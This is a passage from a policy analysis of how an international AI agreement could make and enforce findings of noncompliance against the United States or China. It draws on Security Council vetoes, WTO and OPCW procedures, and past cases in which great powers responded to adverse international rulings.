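China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has neither vetoes nor weighted votes. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, describes its rules in an analysis of the founding agreement. A council of member states makes the decisions, and two-thirds of all members must be present for it to do so. The council tries to reach consensus. If that fails "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

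By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify the agreement, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). If all 38 attended and voted, a decision would need 26 votes, so 13 governments could block it. Thirteen could also prevent a vote by staying away, because the council would then lack a quorum. China would need only 12 partners to block a decision. The governments that signed in July included Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, so China would start with several likely supporters. A government could also delay a vote by insisting that the council hadn't tried hard enough to reach consensus.

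China's acceptance of this rule doesn't mean it would accept the same rule in an AI inspectorate. The organisation has no publicly known power to judge its members, the United States isn't one of them, and China hosts the headquarters. Losing a vote there would harm China much less than being found to have broken limits on training.

Voting rules for a body that could make a finding of noncompliance have received little attention in the wider debate. Wasil and colleagues list which key decisions an AI institution should make, and how, as topics for future work.

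### Would the great powers join without a veto?

The history of nuclear control partly supports Scher and colleagues' view that a powerful state has to be accommodated before it will join. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan at the UN, insisted that no state should be able to use a veto to escape punishment for violating it. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which was never adopted. The veto was only one of the Soviet objections, since the plan would also have let the United States keep its bombs until the control system was working, while the Soviet Union had none.

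Great powers don't always require a veto over findings before they join a body. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the OPCW and the IAEA, two later bodies in which none of them can block a finding alone. In the negotiations that created the WTO, the United States pushed for a stronger dispute system, even though it would be unable to block rulings in cases it lost. China accepted the same system in 2001.

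These governments accepted the risk for reasons that might not apply to AI. As a large exporter, the United States expected to bring many trade complaints of its own. When the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, the United States and Russia had already agreed to destroy most of their stocks. At the IAEA, the nuclear-weapon states had accepted so few obligations that they had little to fear from a vote. An AI agreement like MIRI's would require both major AI powers to stop work they consider vital to their economies and armed forces, and let other governments judge whether they had stopped.

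The United States and China would also have something to gain from giving up the veto, because each would most want to catch the other cheating. A US president who kept the power to block findings against the United States would have to grant China the same power. The two governments would find the exchange worthwhile if they feared a rival that cheated without consequences more than a false accusation they couldn't stop. They would probably worry more about false accusations if they thought the secretariat was biased.

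In the MIRI draft, the same council approves inspections, determines violations and chooses the response, all apparently by consensus. One compromise would be to require consensus only for the response. An inspection would go ahead unless a large majority voted to stop it. A panel of technical experts would decide whether a breach had occurred, and its finding would stand unless the whole council agreed to reject it, as with dispute rulings at the WTO. The accused power could still block any collective penalty, but it couldn't overturn the finding alone.

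A great power might reject even this compromise under the current draft. Article XII permits cyberattacks and even military strikes on the basis of credible evidence, and a panel's finding would be strong evidence of a breach. A finding with no official penalty could therefore still help to justify an attack on American or Chinese data centres. The compromise would be easier to accept if the agreement stated that a finding did not by itself authorise force.

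An accused power might also stop the panel from being formed. In the trade system, appointing judges requires consensus, and the United States has shut down appeals by blocking new appointments. The parties to an AI agreement could guard against this by appointing the panel when the agreement takes effect and keeping its members in office until the council agrees on their successors.

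## Referral to a Security Council where the accused has a veto

A panel of experts might find that the United States or China had broken an AI agreement, but that finding alone would not stop the training or penalize the accused state. The IAEA deals with this problem by reporting cases to the UN Security Council, which has powers that no technical agency has. Five of the Council's 15 members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) are permanent and can each veto its decisions, so either major AI power could block a penalty for its own breach.

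### What the Council can add to a finding

The IAEA's Board can hold a state only to obligations it has already accepted, but the Security Council can impose new ones. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, once the Council determines that there is a threat to international peace, it can order sanctions, such as a ban on trade in certain goods, and can authorise military force if it thinks sanctions would be inadequate. Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives Charter duties priority over any other treaty. A chip-making country that had never joined the AI agreement would still have to obey a Council ban on exports to the state in breach.

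The first Iranian referral had this effect. In February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Iran's safeguards agreement allowed it to enrich uranium under inspection, but in July the Council ordered it to suspend all enrichment. When Iran refused, the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. Russia and China voted for the referral and for every round of sanctions.

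The Council has no duty to act on a referral. In June 2011 the Board referred Syria over its destroyed reactor by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, but they didn't have to use their vetoes in the Council because no draft resolution on the reactor reached a vote there.

### The duty to abstain

The Charter places one limit on states voting in their own cases. Article 27 requires nine votes for any Council decision, and a permanent member can block a decision by voting no unless the question is procedural, such as whether to hold a meeting. But under Article 27(3), a party to a dispute must abstain from decisions under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement, and from a similar class of decisions involving regional bodies.

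Under Chapter VI the Council mostly makes recommendations, such as that two governments negotiate or go to court. The duty to abstain covers votes on these recommendations, but not votes on sanctions or force under Chapter VII. If China obeyed Article 27(3), the Council could recommend that it admit AI inspectors, but China could still veto a penalty for refusing them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on this division at Yalta in February 1945. They were willing to let the Council discuss their disputes but not use force against them.

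Britain followed the rule in 1947, after mines in the Corfu Channel damaged two of its warships. It did not vote on a draft resolution blaming Albania, but the Soviet Union, which was not a party to the dispute, vetoed the draft on Albania's behalf. The last clear application usually cited is from 1960, when Argentina did not vote on its complaint that Israeli agents had abducted Adolf Eichmann from its territory.

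Permanent members have since voted in their own cases with little resistance. A government can call the matter a "situation" rather than a dispute, or deny that it is a party. Drafters often don't specify which chapter a resolution falls under, and nobody outside the Council can force a member to abstain. On 25 February 2022, the day after it invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring the invasion. Eleven members voted for it and three abstained. Norway argued that Russia, as a party, should have abstained, but Russia's vote still counted.

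### The Baruch Plan and the Nicaragua judgment

The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have ended the veto only on punishment for atomic violations. Baruch argued that an agreement was worthless without swift and certain punishment.

Baruch had added this clause on punishment to an earlier American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which relied on warning instead. Under that plan, an international authority would own the dangerous plants and spread them among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once and have time to respond. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the report, thought the clause added little, because punishing the Soviet Union would mean war however the Council voted.

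Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied that agreement among the great powers was the foundation of the UN and that atomic energy was no reason for an exception. His government also objected because countries friendly to the United States held most of the votes. Gromyko proposed a treaty under which states would destroy their bombs within three months and punish violators under their own laws.

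The UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach in December 1946 by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948 nine of the Security Council's 11 members voted to approve the commission's work, but the Soviet Union vetoed the resolution. Acheson was probably right that a voting rule could not have forced a great power to obey. But Baruch wanted to take away a violator's power to stop other governments from agreeing on a lawful response, and the two major AI powers still have that power.

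The United States later used its own veto to block Security Council action on a court judgment against it. In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that it had broken international law by supporting the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, and by laying mines in Nicaraguan waters. Article 94 of the Charter lets the winning state turn to the Security Council if the loser does not comply. On 28 October the United States vetoed a draft resolution calling for full compliance. Eleven members had voted for it, and Britain, France and Thailand had abstained. A similar draft had failed by the same count in July.

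The draft resolution imposed no sanctions, and a court had already ruled that there was a breach. An AI board could hardly send the Council a better-established case. The abstention rule did not clearly apply, because Article 94 is outside Chapter VI. Six days after the veto, the General Assembly voted 94 to 3, with 47 abstentions, to call for compliance, but it could not order the United States to do anything.

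### Investigations that ended with a veto

Russia has used its veto against investigators as well as against sanctions. At first, inspectors in Syria could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In 2015 the Council unanimously created a joint investigation with the OPCW to name those responsible. By the end of 2016 the investigators had blamed the Syrian government, a Russian ally, for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for one mustard-agent attack. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the attacks.

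On 24 October 2017 Russia also vetoed a one-year extension of the investigation. UN News' *Security Council fails to extend mandate of panel* reported that 11 members had voted for the extension. Two days later the investigators concluded that the Syrian government had released sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April, killing more than 80 people. Russia objected that the investigators had never visited the site of the attack. It vetoed two more attempts to extend the investigation, and the investigation ended on 17 November.

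Russia was closer to being the accused in March 2024, when it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The panel had begun reporting on suspected North Korean arms shipments to Russia, which would have violated those sanctions.

| Vetoed draft | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| US compliance with the Nicaragua judgment, October 1986 | 11 | United States | 3 |
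| Extension of the Syria investigation, October 2017 | 11 | Russia, Bolivia | 2 |
| Renewal of the North Korea panel, March 2024 | 13 | Russia | 1 |
| Renewal of the Iran panel, September 2026 | 11 | Russia, China | 2 |

Russia could close the Syria investigation and the North Korea panel because their mandates had end dates. The sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so they remain in force. Russia would need a new resolution to lift them, and the United States could veto it. If the Security Council creates an investigation into AI violations, its mandate should continue until the Council votes to end it. A permanent member could still veto the investigation's creation, but it couldn't close the investigation later by vetoing a renewal.

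### The referral of Iran in September 2026

The IAEA's Board knew that Russia and China could block a response when it referred Iran for the second time. The vote on 9 September was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions and one member not voting. Niger joined Russia and China in opposing the resolution, and the Council was unlikely to take concrete action, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026). The vote was nearly as strong as in 2006, but Russia and China were now against referral.

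The sponsors had reasons to go ahead anyway. The US ambassador, speaking for Britain, France, Germany and the United States, called the referral "necessary to send the message that safeguards obligations are not optional", the Arms Control Association reported. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group said that some saw a chance to add legal pressure to the economic pressure and naval blockade that Iran already faced, but he called the referral "an exercise in futility" (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*).

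On 17 September Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the panel of experts on the sanctions the Council first imposed on Iran after the 2006 referral. Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026) reported 11 votes in favour, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The draft contained no new penalties, but the vetoes left little doubt that a draft with new penalties would also fail.

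The Council met on the referral itself on 27 October, at the request of Western states and Bahrain, according to the Iranian newspaper Kayhan. Russia and China opposed holding the meeting but lost the vote 11 to 2, with two other members abstaining. According to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026), IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the Council that Iran had still not given inspectors the access they needed to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. As of early December, the Council appears to have adopted no resolution in response.

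The votes in September and October had the same count, 11 to 2, but opposite results, because the veto doesn't apply to the agenda. Russia and China had lost three similar votes earlier in the year by the same count. They could block the Council from acting on Iran, but they could not stop it from hearing about Iran. The same would be true for an AI finding against the United States or China. If nine members voted for it, the secretariat's head could present the evidence to the Council in front of the accused state's ambassador.

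The Iranian case is only a partial guide, because two of Iran's main accusers had attacked it. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and another war began in February 2026. At a General Assembly debate on the veto, China blamed the impasse partly on those strikes and on the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)). China and Russia might have been less protective of Iran without the attacks. But if China were the accused, it would not need such a reason to protect itself.

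### Snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal included a "snapback" mechanism that could restore UN sanctions on Iran without a new vote to impose them. Iran limited its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions in resolution 2231. If a party to the deal reported that Iran was seriously failing to perform, the sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia could normally protect Iran with its veto, but under snapback it needed nine votes to keep the sanctions lifted, and the United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution.

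Britain, France and Germany triggered the process in August 2025. A resolution to continue the relief failed on 19 September. A week later, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for an extension, while nine members voted against and two abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). According to the UN Secretariat, the sanctions returned on 27 September (United Nations, *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*). Two days later, the European Union restored its own measures, including a ban on buying Iranian oil.

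Russia and China had voted for resolution 2231 in 2015, but they denied that anyone had validly used its snapback mechanism. Before the vote on 19 September, Russia's delegate said there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" to invoke it and called the three European countries "chronic violators", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Both governments also argue that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025, and that this took the Iranian nuclear file off the Council's agenda. Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work, explains the opposing view that, if snapback was valid, only the paragraphs that suspended sanctions lapsed, and the old sanctions, their committee and its panel of experts all returned.

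The dispute continued inside the sanctions committee. In March 2026 the US ambassador accused Russia and China of blocking the committee's work in order to protect Iran and keep up defence cooperation with it (Geo News' *US and allies clash with Russia, China at UN* (2026)). By June, according to the US delegate, they were also obstructing the committee's regular 90-day report to the Council. The veto in September ended the panel but not the committee, which has no fixed term (The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*). But Council sanctions committees normally work by consensus, so two determined members can keep one almost idle.

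Snapback also works only if other governments accept that the accuser has the right to use it. In August 2020, the United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran two years after leaving the nuclear deal. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members opposed the attempt, most of them arguing that the United States was no longer a participant in the deal. The UN did not restore the sanctions.

In principle, snapback would also work against a permanent member. If China were the accused, it could not stop the sanctions from returning, because the United States could veto any resolution that kept them lifted. But the Council would have to adopt sanctions against both the United States and China in advance, suspend them, and include a rule for their return. Either power could veto that resolution, and neither would be likely to accept it unless the penalties were modest and applied equally to both.

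Washington and Beijing would also worry about false accusations. The Iran deal let a single participant trigger the snapback of UN sanctions without any formal finding of a breach. In an AI agreement, the same rule would let either country impose UN sanctions on the other by complaint alone. A safer rule would allow snapback only after an independent panel had found a breach. Even then, the accused would probably dispute whether the trigger was valid, as Russia and China did over Iran. Disputing it would be harder if an agreed body, such as a court or the panel itself, had to confirm the trigger, but that would not force anyone to carry out the sanctions.

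### The General Assembly

No country has a veto in the General Assembly. Under the 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, the Assembly can take up a threat to peace that the Council has failed to deal with because its permanent members disagree. Nine Council members can call an emergency Assembly session, and because the vote is procedural, no permanent member can veto it. The Council did this two days after Russia vetoed the Ukraine draft in February 2022.

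The Assembly has acted against a large power before. In February 1951 it found, by 44 votes to 7 with nine abstentions, that the communist government in Beijing had engaged in aggression by fighting UN forces in Korea. In May it recommended an embargo on arms and strategic materials. But Beijing did not yet represent China at the UN, and the United States led a large majority among only 60 members. A US accusation against China would have far less support in today's Assembly, which has 193 members, many with close ties to Beijing.

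The Assembly could ask governments to stop selling chips to China, but its recommendations on such matters don't bind states, so a supplier could lawfully ignore the request. Since 2022 the Assembly has also had to meet within ten working days of any Council veto. Russia and China therefore had to defend their September veto in public on 1 October, as Global Issues described. The Assembly's president sent the Council a summary of the debate, but the veto stood.

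### A body that gives itself the power

A treaty's members may be able to name a violator when the Security Council can't. After the Syria investigation ended, Britain and ten other governments called a special session of the conference of all OPCW members. On 27 June 2018, the conference voted 82 to 24, more than the required two-thirds of votes cast, to have the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, which had no veto there, objected that the conference was going beyond the convention and taking over the Security Council's role.

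The secretariat set up a new team, which in April 2020 named the Syrian air force as responsible for three attacks in March 2017. In April 2021, almost three years after the conference's decision, the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. The penalty was mild, but the members had restored a function that Russia had ended and had penalised Syria without the Security Council.

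This approach would be harder to use against a permanent member. The 2018 decision gave the secretariat a mandate to name perpetrators only in Syria. Elsewhere, it could only help members investigate attacks on their own territory. With an AI violation, the evidence would mostly be inside the accused state, which could refuse to cooperate. The accused would also have many more allies than Syria had. If the United States persuaded 18 of the 82 supporters to vote no, the same proposal would get 64 votes to 42, short of the required two-thirds.

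A body's members can give its secretariat the job of naming violators later only if the founding treaty lets them expand the secretariat's tasks. The MIRI draft would not, because the council's two founding members must both agree. Drafters could avoid a legal argument over expanding those tasks by giving the secretariat this job from the start.

### Consequences written into the agreement

The most reliable way to avoid a Security Council veto is to enforce the agreement without the Council. The WTO leaves enforcement to its members. If a government loses a trade dispute and does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods, and reverse consensus applies to that request too. An AI agreement could likewise allow members to cut off chip exports or access to rented computing power for a country that an independent panel found in breach.

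The trade model doesn't transfer completely to AI. A country hurt by unlawful tariffs responds with tariffs of its own, suspending part of what it promised. The equivalent in AI would be for the other power to exceed the training limit too, which would create the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. The penalty therefore has to be the loss of something else the accused values. Withholding chips would work much better against China than against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading ones.

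Penalties in a treaty bind only the governments that have joined it. A non-member could keep selling equipment to the state in breach unless a Chapter VII resolution obliged it to stop. The members of an AI agreement also cannot give themselves a general right to attack one another, because the UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Council's authorisation, and it prevails over other treaties. A power that bombed a rival's data centres under Article XII of the MIRI draft would have to argue that it was defending itself, or that the rival had consented to such attacks by signing. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent to force so far in advance.

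### What a vetoed referral is worth

If the accused state vetoes a response, the board's finding remains valid and the secretariat's evidence becomes part of the UN's records. Every government can also see who blocked the response. After Russia ended the North Korea panel, 11 countries set up their own team to monitor the sanctions, and it published its first report in May 2025. The United States proposed something similar for Iran after the September veto. "Blocking UN monitors must not block scrutiny," its ambassador told the General Assembly (The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026)). He did not explain how the new panel would work, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. Because the panel would lack a UN mandate, Russia and China could more easily dismiss its reports as Western.

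A finding can also make it easier for governments to impose sanctions by themselves. They could cite an international decision as well as their own intelligence, which may persuade parliaments, courts and banks. But a finding provides a weaker legal basis for sanctions than a Council resolution. World trade rules, for example, exempt measures that a state takes under its UN Charter obligations to keep the peace. A vetoed draft creates no such obligation, so governments would have to rely on the national security exception or some other justification.

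Some of the harm from a failed referral falls on the body that made the finding. The accused state could present the Council's silence as proof that the case was weak, much as China did with half of the CTBTO's statement about Lop Nur. The board would also have used up its strongest threat. Before September 2026, Iran could treat the prospect of referral as a reason to negotiate, but afterwards it knew that the Council had met and imposed nothing. The Arms Control Association reported that, after the vote, Iranian officials offered to readmit inspectors only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

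A board dealing with the United States or China could reduce these drawbacks by separating the finding from the referral, as the IAEA's Board did twice with Iran. It could announce the breach, apply any penalties the agreement allowed, and give the accused state a deadline to correct the violation. If the state missed the deadline, the board could still refer the case to the Security Council for a public hearing, as long as the agreement's own penalties did not depend on the Council's response.

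## What great powers have done after adverse findings

If the Security Council can't punish the United States or China, a finding of noncompliance is useful mainly if the accused state changes its behaviour anyway. The political scientist Graham Allison argued that great powers don't in *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers, Will Ignore an International Legal Verdict*, published on 11 July 2016, the day before a tribunal ruled on China's claims in the South China Sea. He claimed that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted an international court's ruling when it believed the ruling infringed its sovereignty or national security.

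Allison cited the American response to the Nicaragua judgment, Russia's refusal to pay for seizing a Dutch ship, and a marine reserve that Britain kept around the Chagos Islands after a tribunal ruled against it. Rappler, a Philippine news site, published a reply noting that major powers have sometimes rejected a ruling and later complied with it. The National Interest's *Can China Really Ignore International Law?* likewise objected that Allison made defiance look normal.

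The phrase "in their view" makes Allison's claim hard to test, because whenever a great power obeys a court, someone can reply that it never thought its security was at stake. Even so, the claim is too strong. Britain told the European Court of Human Rights that banning gay people from its armed forces protected the forces' fighting power. The court ruled against Britain in September 1999, and Britain lifted the ban in January 2000. But Britain didn't have to give up any weapons or territory. A weaker version, that great powers rarely obey when they would have to give up something they consider vital, is more plausible and more relevant to AI.

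### China and the South China Sea

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives a coastal state rights over fish and seabed resources up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. China and the Philippines have both joined it. In 2013 the Philippines began arbitration over China's much wider claims, which cover most of the South China Sea. China refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was about sovereignty over territory, which the convention does not govern.

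The tribunal ruled on 12 July 2016 that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources beyond the zones the convention allows (Hong 2026, *South China Sea Arbitration at 10*). Erickson (2016) counted at least 14 provisions of the convention that the tribunal found China had violated. Among other things, China had built an artificial island on Mischief Reef, inside the Philippines' zone, and had kept Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal.

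China called the award null and void, and still does. It has kept its base on Mischief Reef. In October 2016 it let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, which was closer to what the tribunal required. But the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, had just visited Beijing and set the award aside, so his diplomacy is a better explanation for the change than the ruling. The change didn't last. In 2024 Chinese ships fired water cannon at a Philippine coast guard vessel near the shoal, as a photograph in The Irish Times (2026) shows.

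The award has had more effect on other governments. On its tenth anniversary, 14 of them, including the United States, Japan and Britain, declared it final and legally binding, according to Asia Media Centre's *Manila marks a decade of the South China Sea ruling*. Indonesia, which was not a party to the case, cited it in a 2020 letter to the UN rejecting China's claims. Fulcrum's *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitration Award Did Not Fail* (2026) concedes that China "plainly did not" comply but argues that the award helped make the law of the sea the region's main framework for contesting maritime claims. A finding against a major AI power could similarly give other countries a legal argument for, say, refusing to host its data centres. But China has kept all its artificial islands, and an AI finding that did not stop a banned training run would have failed at its main task.

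### The American steel tariffs of 2002

In March 2002 the United States imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on many steel imports. WTO rules allow temporary tariffs like these only if unforeseen developments have led to a rise in imports that seriously harms domestic producers. The European Union and seven countries complained. A panel ruled against the United States in July 2003, and on 10 November the WTO's Appellate Body held that all ten tariff measures broke the rules (USTR's *Definitive Safeguard Measures on Imports of Certain Steel Products*).

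The United States first rejected the ruling. "We disagree with the overall appellate body findings," a spokesman for the US trade representative said in The Vindicator's *White House faces steel-tariff decision*. But the European Union had prepared its retaliation more than a year earlier. A regulation of June 2002 provided for extra duties on $2,243 million of American exports, to start automatically five days after the WTO condemned the tariffs, according to an EU statement in Scoop's *EU welcomes termination of US steel safeguard* (2003). ASIL's *WTO Rules Against US Safeguard Measures on Steel* reported that lawyers expected the other complainants to seek and receive WTO permission to retaliate too.

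President Bush ended the tariffs on 4 December, 24 days after the appeal ruling and six days before WTO members formally adopted it. His *Statement on the Decision To Terminate Temporary Safeguards* (2003) said they had "achieved their purpose" and did not mention the WTO. He may also have had domestic reasons. According to *WTO Decision Striking Down U. S. Steel Safeguard Measures* (2004), his advisers reportedly believed that the tariffs were eliminating more jobs in industries that used steel than they saved in the steel industry. But the tariffs were supposed to last until 2005, and the European duties were due in mid-December. This timing suggests that the threat of those duties at least determined when he acted.

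Of these cases, this one gives the most support to the hope that a finding can change a great power's conduct quickly. But WTO remedies apply only to the future, so the United States paid no compensation for the 21 months in which it protected its steel industry. At the rate calculated earlier, 1,000 H100 chips would pass the MIRI draft treaty's training limit in about 12 days, so an equally slow case against an AI power would end long after the model was finished.

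### How the United States disabled trade appeals

The United States responded differently to a second WTO ruling on steel. In 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, this time citing national security. WTO panels rejected that justification in December 2022 because the tariffs were not a response to a war or a comparable emergency in international relations. The Biden administration replied that it would not let the WTO decide what American security required. It kept the tariffs, and in January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no judges and so could not hear the case.

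The United States had itself caused the vacancy. The Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. Appointments require consensus, and from 2017 the United States blocked every new one. It complained that members had invented obligations governments never accepted and had missed their deadlines. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, and the body could no longer take new cases.

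WTO members can't adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending. Because the WTO's Appellate Body has no members to hear appeals, a government that loses can block the ruling's adoption indefinitely by appealing. Other governments have done this too, including Indonesia, which appealed a ruling against its ban on exporting nickel ore. The European Union, China and others set up a substitute appeals system among themselves in 2020, but the United States did not join.

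The two steel disputes involved the same country, product and organisation. In the second, unlike in the first, the United States claimed that its security was at stake, and it had a way to prevent the ruling from taking effect. Either difference could explain why it defied the ruling. Retaliation alone didn't get the tariffs removed. China imposed duties in April 2018 without waiting for a ruling, and the United States kept its tariffs on Chinese steel. The contrast between the two disputes supports the weaker version of Allison's claim.

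An AI agreement could avoid the procedural part of the problem by making a ruling final if no appeal judges are available within, say, 30 days. A power that sabotaged the appeals body would then lose its own chance to appeal.

### Russia's payment over the *Arctic Sunrise*

In September 2013, Russia seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship, after activists protested at a Russian oil platform in the Arctic. Russia charged the crew with piracy and hooliganism. The law of the sea generally forbids a state to board a foreign ship that far offshore without the consent of the country whose flag it flies. The Netherlands started arbitration, but Russia refused to take part.

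Oude Elferink (2019), in *Settlement of the Dispute concerning the Arctic Sunrise*, describes what followed. An international tribunal ordered Russia to release the ship and crew while the case continued. Russia did not comply, but in December it freed the crew under a general amnesty, after parliament amended the bill at the last moment to cover their charges. Russia was about to host the Winter Olympics in Sochi, which gave it another reason to free them. It let the ship leave the following June. In August 2015 the arbitrators ruled that the seizure had been illegal, and in 2017 they awarded the Netherlands about €5.4 million, which Russia refused to pay.

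On 17 May 2019 the two governments announced a settlement under which Russia would pay about €2.7 million, half the award (RFE/RL's *Russia, Netherlands Reach Settlement Over Seized Greenpeace Ship*). Their joint statement left both sides' legal positions unchanged, so Russia never accepted that the arbitrators had authority over it. Yet the statement repeats much of the award's language. The governments agreed, for example, that a coastal state "should tolerate some level of nuisance" from protests at sea. Greenpeace International's *Settlement of the Arctic Sunrise case between the Netherlands and Russia* calls this an agreement with the substance of the ruling. Oude Elferink notes that the statement omits the award's link between protest and freedom of navigation.

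Allison cited this dispute in 2016 as an example of defiance. He was right then, but by 2019 Russia had partly complied. The settlement cost Russia a trivial sum and did not limit its armed forces or its oil drilling. It is stronger evidence that governments can compromise after tempers cool than that a ruling can constrain a great power on something important.

### Britain and the Chagos Islands

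Britain separated the Chagos Islands from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent, and removed the inhabitants to make room for an American military base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. In 2019 the International Court of Justice said in a nonbinding opinion that the separation had been unlawful and that Britain should end its rule there as rapidly as possible. The UN General Assembly endorsed the opinion and gave Britain six months to leave, but Britain let the deadline pass.

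Britain and Mauritius began talks in 2022. In May 2025 they signed a treaty that would transfer sovereignty to Mauritius and lease Diego Garcia back to Britain for at least 99 years, at £120 million a year or more. Stephen Doughty, the minister responsible, justified it to Parliament on security grounds, saying the government had inherited a base with "no legal certainty for future operations" (Parallel Parliament's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill* (2026)). Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026) explains that one source of the uncertainty was that other courts had started to rely on the 2019 opinion, and some of their rulings were binding.

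A non-binding opinion led Britain, a nuclear power, to sign a treaty giving up territory with a major military base on it, although Britain kept the use of the base. The opposition Conservatives, who had begun the talks while in government, called the treaty a surrender and disputed that the base was in danger.

The treaty is still not in force. In January 2026 Trump, who had earlier supported the transfer, called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY". Britain needed American agreement to update a 1966 accord on the base, and the bill to implement the treaty ran out of time in Parliament. In September the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said Britain "can't go ahead without American support" (ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026)). In October the foreign secretary acknowledged that Washington would not approve the current terms, according to allAfrica's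 *Navin Ramgoolam réclame des avancées concrètes d'ici décembre* (2026).

On 4 November the British and Mauritian prime ministers agreed to work on a shared plan for the Chagos Islands by the end of the year (The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026)). Mauritius's foreign minister said his country now treats December as a deadline and may choose another course of action if it passes (Asianet Newsable's *Mauritius Sets December Deadline for Chagos Archipelago Agreement Deal* (2026)). Britain still governs the islands.

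A similar delay could happen with AI, because a government willing to correct a breach may need a stronger ally's permission. If an international AI body found Britain in breach over a data centre that American companies or agencies used, the US government might be able to obstruct the remedy even though it was not the accused state.

### Russia's ozone breaches

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its members to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Industrialised countries had to stop producing CFCs, which were common in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1 January 1996, except for a few uses. In May 1995 Russia and four other former communist countries warned that they would miss the deadline.

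The treaty has a committee of ten member governments for such cases, and it treated the warning as a report of noncompliance. That December the full membership adopted a decision that recommended international funding for Russia's phase-out, tied to regular reports and progress on a timetable. The decision also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, and the other members adopted it despite Russia's objection to those limits. After the deadline passed, members recorded the breach at later meetings.

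Russia continued to report to the committee. Several donor governments and the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, helped pay for the phase-out, and Russia ended its CFC production in December 2000, almost five years late. The procedure worked well partly because Russia needed outside money to modernise its industry and the factories had little strategic value. Neither condition would apply to the United States or China if they exceeded a limit on AI training.

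### Changing behaviour without accepting the ruling

Several governments in these cases changed their behaviour while rejecting the ruling or ignoring it in public. No government simply announced that it had been wrong and would obey.

| Case | Time until the main change | What changed | Response to the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, South China Sea | None in ten years | Temporary fishing access | "Null and void" |
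| US steel, 2003 | 24 days after the appeal ruling | Tariffs ended | Disagreed with the findings |
| US steel, 2022 | None | Nothing | Rejected and appealed |
| Russia, *Arctic Sunrise* | Almost four years after the main ruling | Half the damages paid | Legal position unchanged |
| Britain, Chagos | Six years until the treaty | Treaty signed but not in force | Treated the opinion as non-binding |
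| Russia, ozone | Five years | CFC production ended | Objected to the export limits |

For an AI body, a state's behaviour matters more than whether it admits a breach. If the United States stopped a forbidden training run and claimed it had done so only because the project had achieved its purpose, the danger would be gone. The body could make this easier by giving the accused state a short period to correct a breach before the full reasons are published.

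Whether a government accepts a ruling as correct still matters for the next dispute. The United States complied with a WTO ruling in 2003 without conceding that the judges were right, and 16 years later it disabled the WTO's appeals body after complaining about how the judges interpreted the rules. A government that complies only to avoid a penalty may comply again if it faces a similar one, but it has no reason to protect the institution.

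### Management or enforcement

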